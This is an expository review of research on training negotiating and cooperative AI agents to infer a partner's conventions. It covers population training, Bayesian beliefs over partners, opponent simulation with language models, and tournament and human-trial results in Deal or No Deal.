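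A label that identifies the partner removes the uncertainty. Developers can supply one in training because they know which partner they have drawn, but a stranger doesn't come with one. Visible characteristics can act as labels. In a second set of simulations, Axtell and colleagues tagged each member of the society as light or dark and let members remember the two groups' demands separately. The tags had no effect on the game itself. In some runs, members shared equally within their own group, but dark members demanded 70% from light members, who demanded only 30% from them. Each group's demand was the best response to what it had learned to expect from the other. A label can therefore help two bargainers reach a deal while keeping one of them in the worse position.

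The ten-round calculation assumes a partner that never changes, but learning about a partner can also help when the partner is learning too. In *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024), both players in a repeated demand game could adjust. When neither learned about the other, their demands were compatible 77% of the time on average. When both built a model of their opponent from its past demands, they earned more and reached deals more often, even if they were not very willing to negotiate.

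Variety in training is much more useful when an agent can tell its partners apart by how they play. *PopGen* (2026) trained agents for Overcooked with populations of different sizes, keeping the training budget fixed. Larger populations were more varied and raised the agent's score with its worst held-out partner. The agent also changed roles to suit its partner. When the partner fetched onions, the agent took a dish and served the soup, and when the partner took the dish, the agent fetched onions and cooked.

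*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), an earlier study of games in which cooperation conflicts with self-interest, found that the mix of training partners can determine whether an agent learns to respond to its partner's behavior. Agents trained with selfish partners learned to defect whatever their partner did. Agents trained with some mostly cooperative and some mostly uncooperative partners did learn to respond, but they tended to cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators.

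An agent can have plenty of evidence and still not use it. Ni and colleagues show this in a game of 16 rounds. In each round, one player sees a number from 1 to 4 and signals it with one of four actions. The other player either guesses the number, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong, or passes for no points. The number is then revealed. Each pair of training partners develops its own code, so a player who meets a new partner has to work out the code during the game.

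If all possible codes are equally common, a fixed reading of the actions is right only a quarter of the time and loses an average of half a point per guess, so the best fixed policy is to always pass. A player who passed only on new actions and otherwise used the number revealed earlier would average about 12 points. As the number of training partners grew, though, the ordinary population-trained agent settled into a fixed, general-purpose policy and fell behind a method that inferred which kind of partner it had. Ni and colleagues suggest that agents learn such a policy easily and then have trouble moving away from it, because adapting requires several distinct strategies and a memory of the partner.

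Even an agent that adapts successfully can earn less with a given partner than an agent trained only for that partner. *ConventionPlay* acknowledges this possibility for its own agents, which have a network with memory so that they can infer a partner's strategy. In the ten-round demand game, the shortfall is 1.67 points in total, all from the first round.

### No policy is best against every opponent

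Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, prove that in two negotiation games no policy is the best response to every partner, however well it adapts within a negotiation. In one game, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. In the other, two players trade resources that they value differently. Both games let players send messages in ordinary language along with their offers.

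The proof starts with any policy the agent might use and finds the opening message the agent is least likely to send. If there are M possible messages, the probability of sending this one is at most 1 in M. The proof then constructs an opponent that treats the message as a password. If the agent opens with it, the opponent accepts any offer that leaves the opponent no worse off than no deal would. If the agent opens with anything else, the opponent ends the negotiation.

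In Liu and colleagues' experiments with the price game, the item costs the seller 43 and the buyer can pay up to 63, which leaves a surplus of 20. A seller designed for the password opponent would send the password, ask for 63 and earn all 20. If there were 1,000 possible messages, the original policy would earn at most 0.02 on average.

The proposition therefore shows that no policy can earn the maximum against every possible opponent in a single negotiation. Even a policy that adapts during the negotiation fails, because the password opponent leaves before the agent can learn anything. The demand game already shows that no fixed demand is best against every opponent. The proposition adds that a policy can miss almost all of what it could have earned, even in a game with several turns.

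The proof doesn't rule out a policy that is best on average against a known population, which is the goal of population training, or one that does well against all the partners an agent is likely to meet. The password opponent rejects excellent offers for no benefit to itself, like the saboteurs that diversity training can produce. The proof also covers only one negotiation. An agent that met the same opponent repeatedly could try other messages, and Liu and colleagues use the result to argue for adapting between negotiations.

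They also tested more ordinary opponents by instructing language models to negotiate in one of seven styles, which included being cunning, feigning desperation, valuing fairness and acting purely rationally. They paired every style with every other in the price game, and none was consistently the best. This suggests that a negotiator's success can depend heavily on its opponent even when the opponent doesn't require a password, though it doesn't rule out a better style that they didn't test.

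## Getting the agent to infer a partner's convention

To adapt, an agent needs a way to adjust its demands based on what its partner has done. The simplest approach is to give the policy a memory, which it learns to use during training. Developers can also build the inference in by having the agent keep a belief about which partner it faces, choose among ready-made responses, or simulate the partner before each move.

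### A policy with memory

A policy with memory receives a record of earlier play along with the current situation, but it is not told what to look for. If the training partners differ from one another, and their early behaviour predicts what they will do later, using the record earns more reward, so training reinforces its use.

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) measured how much such a memory helps a poker agent that plays many hands against the same opponent. One neural network condenses each finished hand into a short list of numbers, and another combines these summaries. The agent trained against earlier versions of itself and against scripted opponents with obvious weaknesses, such as one that nearly always raises. Murgoci and colleagues then tested the same trained agent with and without the record of past hands. The table gives its winnings per hand, in units of the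 larger compulsory bet. Leduc and Kuhn are small versions of poker with six and three cards.

| Game and opponents | With past hands | Without past hands |
|---|---|---|
| **Leduc, scripts met in training** | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| **Leduc, new scripts** | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| **Kuhn, scripts met in training** | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| **Kuhn, new scripts** | 0.10 | 0.03 |

In Leduc poker, about half of the agent's winnings depended on its memory, and the benefit was no smaller against new opponents. The gap probably doesn't come from hiding the memory of an agent that had trained with one, since a separate agent that never had a memory won only about 0.5 against the scripted opponents from training. But poker is zero-sum, so there was no surplus to recover, and the agent used its memory only to take more. A bargainer also needs memory to avoid breakdowns.

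### Learning without partner labels

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, a February 2026 paper from a Google team, examines what leads an agent to use its memory. It uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 100 rounds per game. In each round, the two players get 1 point each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other player loses 1.

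A learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents received no labels, so they could identify a partner only from its play.

The team used two training methods. One was a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The other trained a network to predict the rest of the game, including the agent's own moves, and simulated 15 rounds ahead to estimate what each action would earn. The agent then chose actions with probabilities proportional to

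predicted probability of the action × exp(β × estimated payoff)

where β sets how strongly the estimates change the agent's habits.

With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. Without the fixed strategies, they ended up defecting against each other. The same happened when the team kept the fixed strategies but gave the agents a label identifying each partner, either by a fixed strategy's five probabilities or as another learner.

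Further experiments suggest why. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify which one it faced and switch to the best response within the game. The team froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means getting an adaptive partner to cooperate on unfair terms. With the standard algorithm, it scored about 1.25 points a round, more than the 1 point from mutual cooperation.

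When the team trained two extorting agents against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation. With the standard algorithm, some runs later fell back into mutual defection. The team explains the effect of labels by saying that an agent has to infer its partner's strategy from play before the partner can influence it this way. An agent that already knows it faces another learner has less reason to respond to what that learner does.

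Part of this should carry over to dividing a surplus, because a varied population without labels gives a bargainer the same reason to learn from a partner's play and makes it vulnerable to the same kind of pressure. For example, an agent might demand 5 in the first round of the demand game and then demand whatever its partner left in the previous round. Over ten rounds, a partner who always demands 5 gets 50 points. A partner who always demands 7 gets nothing in the first round but 63 points in the other nine, while the agent gets 27.

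The move from mutual extortion to cooperation is less likely to carry over to bargaining. The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious outcome to agree on, whereas two bargainers who both hold out for 7 could settle on any of several splits.

The harm from labels may not carry over to the demand game either. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the better choice whatever the partner does. But in the demand game, the best demand depends on the partner, so an agent that knows its partner will demand 7 can demand 3 and get a deal.

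In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had one agent play a game much like Deal or No Deal with a community whose members differed in how much they cared about the other side's reward. They found that the agent negotiated better when it could tell its partners apart. Strangers come without identity labels, though, so a developer who expects the agent to meet them still has good reason to withhold labels during training.

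The same study supports the earlier point that talk is weaker evidence than offers. Pairs of self-interested agents achieved 75% of the highest possible joint reward when they could exchange only arbitrary symbols, 77% when they couldn't communicate at all, and 87% when they could exchange symbols and also see each other's proposals, which were binding if accepted. Cao and colleagues suspect that talk failed partly because the agents had no memory of earlier games, so they couldn't punish a partner for a misleading message.

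### A belief over the population

Instead of hoping that a network learns to infer, developers can program the inference with Bayes' rule. Li and colleagues do this in GenBR (Generative Best Response), the search method behind their population-trained agents for Deal or No Deal. The agent starts with the PSRO mixture, which gives each partner k in the population a weight wₖ. As the negotiation proceeds, it updates these weights:

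P(partner k | moves so far) = wₖ × Lₖ ÷ Σⱼ wⱼ × Lⱼ

Here Lₖ is the probability that partner k would have made all the moves the agent has seen from its partner.

Suppose the population has three partners, who want 7, 5 and 3 points, and the agent keeps proposing an even split. The table shows how its belief changes when the partner says no.

| | Partner who wants 7 | Partner who wants 5 | Partner who wants 3 |
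|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting weight** | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| **Chance of rejecting an even split** | 90% | 20% | 10% |
| **Belief after one rejection** | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| **Belief after two rejections** | 86% | 13% | 1% |

After one rejection, for instance, the weight on the first partner is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, out of a total of 0.32. Suppose the two sides must now make final demands, as in the demand game. At the start, a demand for 5 would have earned 4 points on average and a demand for 3 would have earned 3. After the rejection, a demand for 5 earns only 2.2 on average, so the agent should switch to 3.

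The starting weights affect how quickly the agent concedes. If the partner who wants 7 starts at 2% and the one who wants 5 at 78%, the agent's belief that it faces the tougher partner is 9% after one rejection, 33% after two and 69% after three. The agent should demand 3 only when this belief passes 40%, so it now takes three rejections instead of one. That is much of a game of Deal or No Deal, where each side has at most five turns. The choice of PSRO solver therefore affects how much evidence the agent needs before it concedes.

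In Deal or No Deal, the agent also has to allow for the partner's private values, since Ben's claim to both hats could reflect these instead of a tough convention. GenBR handles the two unknowns together:

P(values and partner | evidence) = P(values | evidence) × P(partner | values and evidence)

A neural network estimates the first factor, and Bayes' rule gives the second. If hats are worth a lot to Ben, his claim is weak evidence that he is tough, because a moderate partner might easily have made the same claim. It is stronger evidence if hats are worth little to him.

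Before each move, the agent repeatedly draws a set of values and a partner from these probabilities and simulates how the negotiation might continue. It then makes the move it tried most often in the simulations. Li and colleagues tested the network against three fixed opponents. At first it was about as useful as guessing the values at random, but with more training it did as well as the exact probabilities, which usually take too much computation to calculate.

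Besides the even spread of starting weights, Li and colleagues suggest that using the Nash product in the search may have helped their fairest agent adapt to different partners. They didn't test the two separately.

### Partners the belief leaves out

Bayes' rule can only redistribute probability among the partners on the list. If the list contains partners who always demand 3, 5 or 7 and the real partner demands 6, that demand has zero probability under all three, and the formula divides zero by zero.

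Developers can prevent this by assuming that partners sometimes make mistakes, but the agent may still fail to adapt if it treats all mistakes as equally likely. Suppose each of the three listed partners makes its usual demand 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other whole numbers from 1 to 9 at random. A demand for 6 then has a probability of 1.25% under all three, so it doesn't change the agent's belief. Starting from equal weights, the agent keeps demanding 5, expecting about 3.3 points a round. If the partner keeps demanding 6, the agent gets nothing, although a demand for 4 would have succeeded every time.

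Now suppose mistaken demands are usually next to the partner's normal demand. A demand for 6 then rules out the partner who demands 3 and leaves the other two about equally likely. The agent should demand 3, since a demand for 5 would succeed only about half the time. It gets a deal, but 1 point goes unclaimed in every round.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, give a condition under which Bayesian learning works. In an infinitely repeated game, players whose beliefs are compatible with the strategies in use eventually predict future play accurately. If they also choose strategies that maximise their expected payoffs, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Giving the partner's true strategy some initial weight, however small, is enough to satisfy the condition. An agent that considers only demands of 3, 5 and 7 gives no weight to a partner who always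 demands 6.

Adding all nine whole-number demands to the list would fix this example, but a partner can also change its demand in response to earlier rounds, and nobody can list every way of doing that. Even when the condition holds, the result guarantees only an equilibrium in the long run. That equilibrium could be a split of 7 and 3, and the agent may have only five turns to reach it.

*Almost-Rational Learning of Nash Equilibrium without Absolute Continuity* drops the condition. Its players may start with beliefs that give the truth no weight, but with some small probability they revise beliefs that are predicting badly. Their play still converges to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. A bargaining agent could apply the same idea by checking how probable its partner's demands are under each partner on its list. In the example with random mistakes, three demands for 6 in a row have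 a probability of 1 in 512,000 under every listed partner. An agent that notices this could set its list aside and respond directly to the demands it has seen.

### Choosing among stored responses

An agent can also learn several responses and choose one during play. In Overcooked, Ni and colleagues group training partners that play well with each other's teammates, then train one best response for each group, so no single policy has to suit every partner.

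The agent chooses a response using networks trained to predict a partner's next high-level action, such as picking up an onion. Each group of partners has its own network, and a general network is trained on partners from all the groups. During a game, the agent finds the group whose network's predictions have been closest to those of the general network and uses the response for that group. In bargaining, the networks could instead predict whether a partner will repeat its claim, concede an item or accept.

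Ni and colleagues trained with ten partners and tested with ten others. Their method matched or beat a single policy trained on the same population in six of seven kitchens when players could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. In the hardest kitchen, enlarging the training population also improved their method more than it improved the single policy.

A rival method used Bayes' rule to choose among stored responses. It more often picked the action that the test partner's own teammate would have chosen, but its average score was lower, so copying a partner's familiar teammate evidently does not ensure the best result.

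One weakness of this approach in bargaining is that the agent has no evidence at first, so it begins with a random response. If the stored responses are demands of 7, 5 and 3, and partners who demand 3, 5 and 7 are equally common, a random choice averages 2.89 points in the first round, compared with 3.33 for demanding 5.

The best response to the most likely partner can also be the wrong choice. If the agent thinks there is a 55% chance that its partner demands 5 and a 45% chance that it demands 7, the best response to the more likely partner is to demand 5. That earns 2.75 points on average, while demanding 3 earns 3 points with either partner. An agent that keeps a probability for each possible partner can take both into account.

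### Simulating the partner

A developer can give a language model a kind of memory by including the record of past negotiations in the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested whether this is enough. They had two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash haggle over a price 20 times in a row for each pairing of the same seven negotiating styles as before. At the start of each negotiation, the models received the earlier prices and rewards and were told to reflect on them and improve. In most pairings, the first player earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

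Their remedy adapts fictitious play, an old method in which a player counts how often an opponent has made each move and then chooses the best response to those frequencies. Counting doesn't work for negotiation in ordinary language, since the same message rarely appears twice. Liu and colleagues therefore have a second language model read the record, summarise the opponent's habits and play the opponent's part:

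```
before each move:
    propose five different strategies and write a message for each
    for each message:
        simulate the rest of the negotiation,
            with the second model playing the opponent
    send the message with the highest simulated reward
```

When the opponent's response is uncertain, the second model is instructed to assume whichever response is best for the agent. This makes the agent more likely to try demands it hasn't tested. Liu and colleagues prove that the agent's loss from an inaccurate opponent model grows at most in proportion to that model's total error over the opponent's turns. In the experiments, the second model's simulations became better at identifying the best message as the record grew.

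The table shows how much two methods changed the reward, compared with the same model run normally. Longer thinking lets a model reason for longer before it answers, but Llama 3.3 has no such mode. In the exchange game, each player starts with 25 units of a resource that is worth more to the other player and 5 units of one that is worth more to itself.

| Model and method | Price game, as buyer | Price game, as seller | Exchange game, moving first | Exchange game, moving second |
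|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4, longer thinking** | +2.02 | −1.47 | +27.45 | −0.71 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4, opponent simulation** | +3.02 | +2.80 | +30.65 | +1.92 |
| **Qwen3, longer thinking** | −0.42 | +11.18 | −7.17 | +16.89 |
| **Qwen3, opponent simulation** | +10.04 | +18.54 | +8.95 | +29.65 |
| **Llama 3.3, opponent simulation** | +4.80 | +14.74 | +13.27 | +6.08 |

Opponent simulation beat every other method in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The study doesn't give a unit for these gains, so they can be used to rank the methods but can't be converted into shares of the surplus. Some differences are small compared with the margins of error, especially for Claude.

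Much of the benefit depended on simulating different strategies. When Qwen3 played the buyer, the method gained 10.04 with messages based on five distinct strategies, but only 1.60 with five independent attempts at a message. Simulation also uses many more tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) than ordinary play. For Gemini, four candidates used about 11 times as many tokens and ten used 29 times as many, but the gains were nearly the same (12.13 and 12.73).

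In the price game, a higher reward doesn't necessarily mean that the pair recovered more surplus. Any deal between the seller's cost and the buyer's budget creates the same 20 points, so an agent can gain by closing more deals or by getting a better price. The exchange game is more informative because players can create more value by trading more. Their combined value in that game was highest when both used opponent simulation. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may learn more from the record without this help.

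### When both sides adapt

Most of these methods assume, at least roughly, that the partner has habits to discover. If the partner is also adapting, its habits change in response to the agent.

Suppose two agents are splitting 10 points per round. Each demands whatever the other left in the previous round, and both begin by demanding 7. The first deal fails. Both then demand 3, which leaves 4 points unclaimed, and in the third round both return to 7. This cycle repeats indefinitely, so together they earn only 6 of the 20 points available every two rounds. Either agent would have split all 10 points by the second round with a partner whose demand never changed.

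A longer memory doesn't necessarily help. Suppose both agents use fictitious play, responding to how often the other has made each demand in all past rounds. If both demanded 7 in one round and 3 in another, each expects the other to demand 3 half the time. Demanding 7 then earns 3.5 points on average and demanding 3 earns 3, so both demand 7 again. After that failure, each expects a 3 only a third of the time and goes back to demanding 3. The cycle continues because each agent assumes the other chooses its demands with fixed probabilities, when the other is reacting to it.

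Randomness can break the cycle. If each agent has a 50% chance of keeping its previous demand, there is a 50% chance in each round that exactly one of them changes. They then reach 7 and 3 or 3 and 7, and neither has a reason to change its demand again. This takes two rounds of adjustment on average, but which agent gets the larger share is random.

The agents could instead move only halfway toward what the other left. Two agents that start at 7 would then both move to 5 and stay there. Any two starting demands will add up to 10 after one adjustment, which divides the full amount. But an agent can exploit this rule by starting high. If one starts at 9 and the other at 5, they settle at 7 and 3.

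Moving halfway also works badly with a partner who never moves. If that partner demands 7 and the agent starts at 5, the agent's next demands are 4, 3.5 and 3.25. These approach 3 but never reach it, so every deal fails unless the agent eventually rounds down. No fixed speed of adjustment suits both kinds of partner, so the agent also has to infer whether its partner is adapting.

Mutual adaptation can still work, as it did in the 2024 simulations of a repeated demand game. Developers therefore need to test adaptive agents with other adaptive agents as well as with fixed partners.

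### Swapping the partner

A well-chosen compromise can also earn a good average score, so developers need a separate test for inference. They can swap the partner without telling the agent and see whether the agent changes its demands. The table shows what three agents would do if the partner demanded 3 for three rounds and a replacement demanded 7 from the fourth round on. The Bayesian agent assumes that its partner never changes and that the partner's convention is to demand 3, 5 or 7, with random mistakes.

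| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner's demand** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **Agent with one compromise demand** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Agent that takes what the partner last left** | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Bayesian agent** | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

The compromise agent never reacts. The Bayesian agent infers its partner's convention, but it needs four rounds with the replacement to outweigh what it learned from the first partner. If the test ended after the sixth round, the Bayesian agent would wrongly appear to have stopped responding to evidence. Developers should also run the test with the agent's memory cleared between partners, to distinguish slow relearning from a failure to infer the convention.

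A change in demands isn't proof of inference either, because many negotiators lower their demands as a deadline approaches, whoever they face. In Deal or No Deal, developers should give the agent the same pool, values and seat with each partner, and compare its offers on the same turn. If the agent moves first, its opening offers should be the same on average, because it has no evidence about the partner yet. A consistent difference would mean that something other than the partner's behaviour is revealing who the partner is. If the agent's later offers don't depend on the partner, it is following a schedule. The test should also include conventions missing from training, such as a partner who demands 6, to check whether the agent can adjust to a new demand or only recognise the old ones.

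## Results in Deal or No Deal with artificial and human partners

Li and Wellman (2024) compared training methods in Deal or No Deal, including fictitious co-play, PSRO, and the kind of self-play that produced the fictitious co-play agent's partners. Their comparison is therefore the cleanest test so far of whether training with a partner population helps an agent bargain with unfamiliar partners. Two other studies used human partners, but one changed several things at once and the other did not use a partner population.

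### Seventeen methods in one tournament

Li and Wellman trained 14 kinds of agent, added the random, soft and tough scripts, and used ten seeds for each of the 17 methods. They ran 20,000 games for every pairing of policies and treated each method as a random draw from its ten seeds, so every score averages over separate training runs. To measure how much the choice of seeds mattered, they resampled the seeds and recalculated the results a million times. Most of the trained agents had come close to an equilibrium with their own partners, so a low score with others usually doesn't mean that training was unfinished.

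The self-play baseline was independent PPO. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, and "independent" means that the two players have separate neural networks. The fictitious co-play agent trained with the usual three checkpoints from each of 32 such runs. Li and Wellman used joint payoff to choose the halfway checkpoint. They also trained this agent with PPO, so the main difference between the two methods is the population of training partners.

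Every method played two versions of the game. In the first, the players have ten turns and lose nothing by waiting. In the second, they have up to 30 turns, but each round has a 12.5% chance of ending the game without a deal, and the value of a deal shrinks by 6.5% per round. The table gives each method's regret against an equilibrium mixture of all the methods, and the Nash product of the agent's payoff and the mixture's.

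| Method | Regret, no time pressure | Nash product, no time pressure | Regret, time pressure | Nash product, time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent PPO self-play** | 0.77 | 30.2 | 0.75 | 36.4 |
| **Fictitious co-play** | 1.12 | 38.7 | 0.36 | 43.3 |
| **PSRO, final mixture** | 0.42 | 38.3 | 0.49 | 39.9 |
| **PSRO, newest policies only** | 0.41 | 39.2 | 0.91 | 35.7 |
| **R-NaD self-play** | 0.05 | 42.0 | 0.05 | 44.1 |
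| **R-NaD with search** | 0.00 | 44.0 | 0.00 | 43.7 |
| **Soft script** | 3.19 | 27.0 | 1.92 | 36.0 |
| **Tough script** | 1.80 | 6.6 | 4.54 | 2.3 |

Training against the population raised the Nash product in both versions of the game, but it lowered regret only under time pressure. Fictitious co-play had the sixth lowest regret with time pressure and the 14th lowest without it, where it beat only the three scripts.

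The Nash product is only a proxy for recovered surplus, because it also rises when the same total is divided more evenly. A 7-and-3 split gives 21 and a 5-and-5 split gives 25, though both use all 10 points. But regret and the Nash product together allow a rough estimate of each side's payoff. The leading methods have almost no regret and a Nash product of about 44, so the equilibrium mixture earns about 6.6 points against itself. Subtracting a method's regret from 6.6 gives the agent's payoff, and dividing the method's Nash product by that payoff gives the partner's.

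| | Agent's points | Partner's points | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play, no time pressure** | 5.9 | 5.1 | 11.0 |
| **Fictitious co-play, no time pressure** | 5.5 | 7.0 | 12.5 |
| **Self-play, time pressure** | 5.9 | 6.2 | 12.1 |
| **Fictitious co-play, time pressure** | 6.2 | 6.9 | 13.2 |

These estimates are approximate because the published scores are averages over many resampled tournaments. They suggest that without time pressure, training against the population raised joint points from about 83% to 94% of what the leading agents earn among themselves. All of that gain went to the partner, and the agent lost about a third of a point. Under time pressure, both sides gained.

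### Why agreeable agents need a deadline

Li and Wellman noticed that fictitious co-play consistently produced collaborative agents that were quick to agree. The agents train with frozen partners that never change their demands when pressed, so the agents learn to defer to them. *ConventionPlay* also describes this weakness in cooperative games.

Deferring loses many points when delay carries no penalty. A tough opponent can refuse every offer until the last few turns, when the game resembles an ultimatum, and an agent that agrees easily will have conceded long before then. Time pressure penalizes refusal, since each round of delay leaves 0.875 × 0.935, or 82%, of a deal's expected value, so accepting 6 points now is as good as waiting a round for 7.3. The scripts' results fit this explanation. The soft script, which accepts everything, had much more regret than the tough one without time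 pressure and much less with it.

PSRO, by contrast, fell from seventh to tenth on regret with its final mixture, and from sixth to 13th with its newest policies. Li and Wellman don't explain the drop, but another of their findings may be relevant. When they recorded which method earned the most against each opponent, independent PPO was often the best response to itself, which suggests that its agents had overfitted to partners trained the same way. PSRO was sometimes the best response to itself, but fictitious co-play seldom was. Li and Wellman suspect that the equilibrium PSRO selects in each round makes the two players' policies depend on each other, whereas fictitious co-play draws partners with equal probability. This dependence might hurt PSRO's agents more under time pressure, since they have less time to recover from a mismatch, but nobody has tested this.

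### Why search came out ahead

The same four methods had the lowest regret in both versions, and three of them search before each move. As in GenBR, the search estimates the partner's private values from the partner's offers and simulates how the negotiation might continue. Adding search to a trained network reduced its regret in every case. For independent PPO, regret fell from 0.77 to 0.48 without time pressure and from 0.75 to 0.45 with it. Li and Wellman suggest that the searching agent responds better to the network it was built on, and that the agent and the network behave similarly against everyone else.

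None of the top four methods trained with a partner population. Three of them use search, which can infer what a partner values from its offers but not which convention it follows, because the search models the partner as playing like the agent's own network. The fourth is R-NaD, a form of self-play that penalises the policy for straying from an earlier version of itself. It comfortably beat both population methods with far less training. According to the published settings, fictitious co-play used more than 30 million games, including those that trained its partners, while a single PPO self-play run used one million.

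In this game, the choice of learning algorithm mattered more than whether the agent trained with a population. A population might still help a strong learner, but Li and Wellman built theirs from independent PPO, one of the weaker self-play methods, and didn't try a population of R-NaD or search agents. Their regret score also favours agents that bargain well with the strongest opponents. Against all the methods weighted equally, fictitious co-play averaged 5.80 points without time pressure and independent PPO averaged 5.65, so the population helped a little by that measure even though regret went up.

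### Agents against people

Li and colleagues tested population-trained agents with people in the version of the game without chat. They recruited 346 participants online and paid them ten cents a point on top of a fixed fee. Of these, 217 played against each other and 129 played one game against each of five agents. Every game had a two-minute limit.

Four of the agents came from a pool of more than 100 trained with PSRO and search. Li and colleagues played all the agents in the pool against one another and picked two of the most competitive (Comp1 and Comp2), the most cooperative (Coop) and the one whose games had the smallest payoff gaps (Fair). The fifth agent was the best of several trained by ordinary self-play, and it didn't use search.

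| Partner | Person's points | Agent's points | Average per party | Share of human-pair average | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Another person** | 6.93 | – | 6.93 | 100% | 48.0 |
| **Fair** | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 | 97% | 44.2 |
| **Coop** | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 | 93% | 41.4 |
| **Self-play** | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 | 89% | 38.1 |
| **Comp2** | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 | 83% | 33.1 |
| **Comp1** | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 | 76% | 28.1 |

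Players score zero if they fail to agree, so the percentages are a form of recovered surplus, with pairs of people instead of self-play as the benchmark. Fair came close to that benchmark. Its 95% confidence interval of 6.34 to 7.01 points includes the human average but also slightly overlaps the self-play agent's interval of 5.82 to 6.56.

Much of Fair's success came from letting people have more. People earned more when bargaining with Fair than with each other, while Fair earned about half a point less than the self-play agent. Li and colleagues had chosen Fair because the payoff gaps in its games with other agents were small, but its gap with people was 1.41 points, the largest of the five.

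Population training in general can't explain the results with human partners, since Comp1 and Comp2 also had it and did worse than the self-play agent. The agents' search objectives also differed. Fair and Coop searched for moves with a high Nash product, while Comp2 maximised its own points and Comp1 maximised its own points minus a penalty for inequality.

This confound is especially clear with Comp1 and Fair, which used the same PSRO solver but finished at opposite ends of the table, so something other than the solver must explain the gap. The search target is an obvious candidate, but the two agents also chose their moves differently after training. Comp1 drew on its final mixture of policies, while Fair searched with a running belief about which member of its population it was facing. Their training partners differed too, because each agent trained within a population that shared its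 search target. Varying these differences one at a time could show whether Fair had learned to adapt or simply preferred balanced deals.

Changes in the Nash product don't settle this either. Coop scored 44.5 with a copy of itself and 41.4 with people, and Li and colleagues suspect it had overfitted to conventions that agents learn. Fair's score rose from 42.6 to 44.2. But the self-play agent's score rose much more, from 23.5 to 38.1, and there is no reason to think it had learned to adapt to people. It bargained badly with its own copy, and most people were easier to deal with.

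Li and colleagues also left out games that ran over the two-minute limit, which were 15.2% of games with agents and 6.3% of games between people. If all of these games scored zero, and Fair had its proportionate share, its figure would drop from 97% to about 87%. The design may have caused some of the extra timeouts, because the agents waited about ten seconds before each move to seem more natural. A negotiation that used all ten turns would have spent about 50 of its 120 seconds on these pauses.

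### Recovered surplus between the agents

Li and colleagues also published the joint points for every pairing of the five agents, including each agent with a copy of itself, so recovered surplus can be calculated directly.

| Agent | Joint points with its own copy | Average joint points with the other four | Recovered surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 9.70 | 10.51 | 108% |
| **Comp1** | 9.94 | 10.36 | 104% |
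| **Comp2** | 10.09 | 10.10 | 100% |
| **Fair** | 13.05 | 11.95 | 92% |
| **Coop** | 13.34 | 12.17 | 91% |

Ranking the agents by this ratio nearly reverses their order by joint points with strangers. The self-play agent reaches 108% only because it does so poorly with its own copy. Dividing every agent's joint points with strangers by 13.34, the best self-play result in the table, gives 91% for Coop, 90% for Fair, and between 76% and 79% for the other three.

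Coop and the self-play agent earned 12.68 points together on average, but the self-play agent took 7.05 of them, leaving Coop with 5.63. The self-play agent averaged only 4.85 when paired with a copy of itself.

Each row describes one trained agent, chosen from a large pool for its style of play, so the table can't show how reliably a training method produces such agents. Fair and Coop also differ from the self-play agent in all the ways that confound the human trial.

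### Changing a single training partner

In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) used the original game with written dialogue. They wanted to fix a flaw in the usual method for training agents to play it. That method first trains a model to imitate recorded human dialogues, then improves one copy by reinforcement learning against a frozen copy.

The frozen copy is too agreeable because about 80% of the recorded dialogues end in a deal. In one example, it accepted two books that were worth nothing to it and left its partner with 8 points. An agent that practises with such a partner learns that it can insist on almost anything, but people often walk away from negotiations with that agent. When two of these agents negotiate with each other, both keep repeating their demands.

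Chawla and colleagues trained six agents, using two rewards and three training partners. The selfish reward was the agent's own points. The fair reward also penalised any gap between the two players:

agent's points − 0.75 × |agent's points − partner's points|

Under the fair reward, a 5-and-5 split is worth 5 to each side, while a 7-and-3 split is worth 4 to the side that gets more and nothing to the other. The first two agents, one with each reward, trained against the imitation model. Each then served as a frozen partner for two more agents, again one with each reward. Training games that reached 20 messages counted as failures, and neither side got any points.

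About 100 people then negotiated with each agent, one conversation per person. The table gives the average points, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Agent's reward | Training partner | Person's points | Agent's points | Joint points | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | Imitation model | 4.70 | 5.58 | 10.28 | 19.8% |
| **Selfish** | Selfish agent | 6.18 | 5.90 | 12.09 | 9.7% |
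| **Selfish** | Fair agent | 4.59 | 5.20 | 9.79 | 24.4% |
| **Fair** | Imitation model | 5.72 | 5.99 | 11.71 | 5.2% |
| **Fair** | Selfish agent | 5.59 | 5.80 | 11.39 | 5.2% |
| **Fair** | Fair agent | 5.87 | 6.04 | 11.91 | 6.0% |

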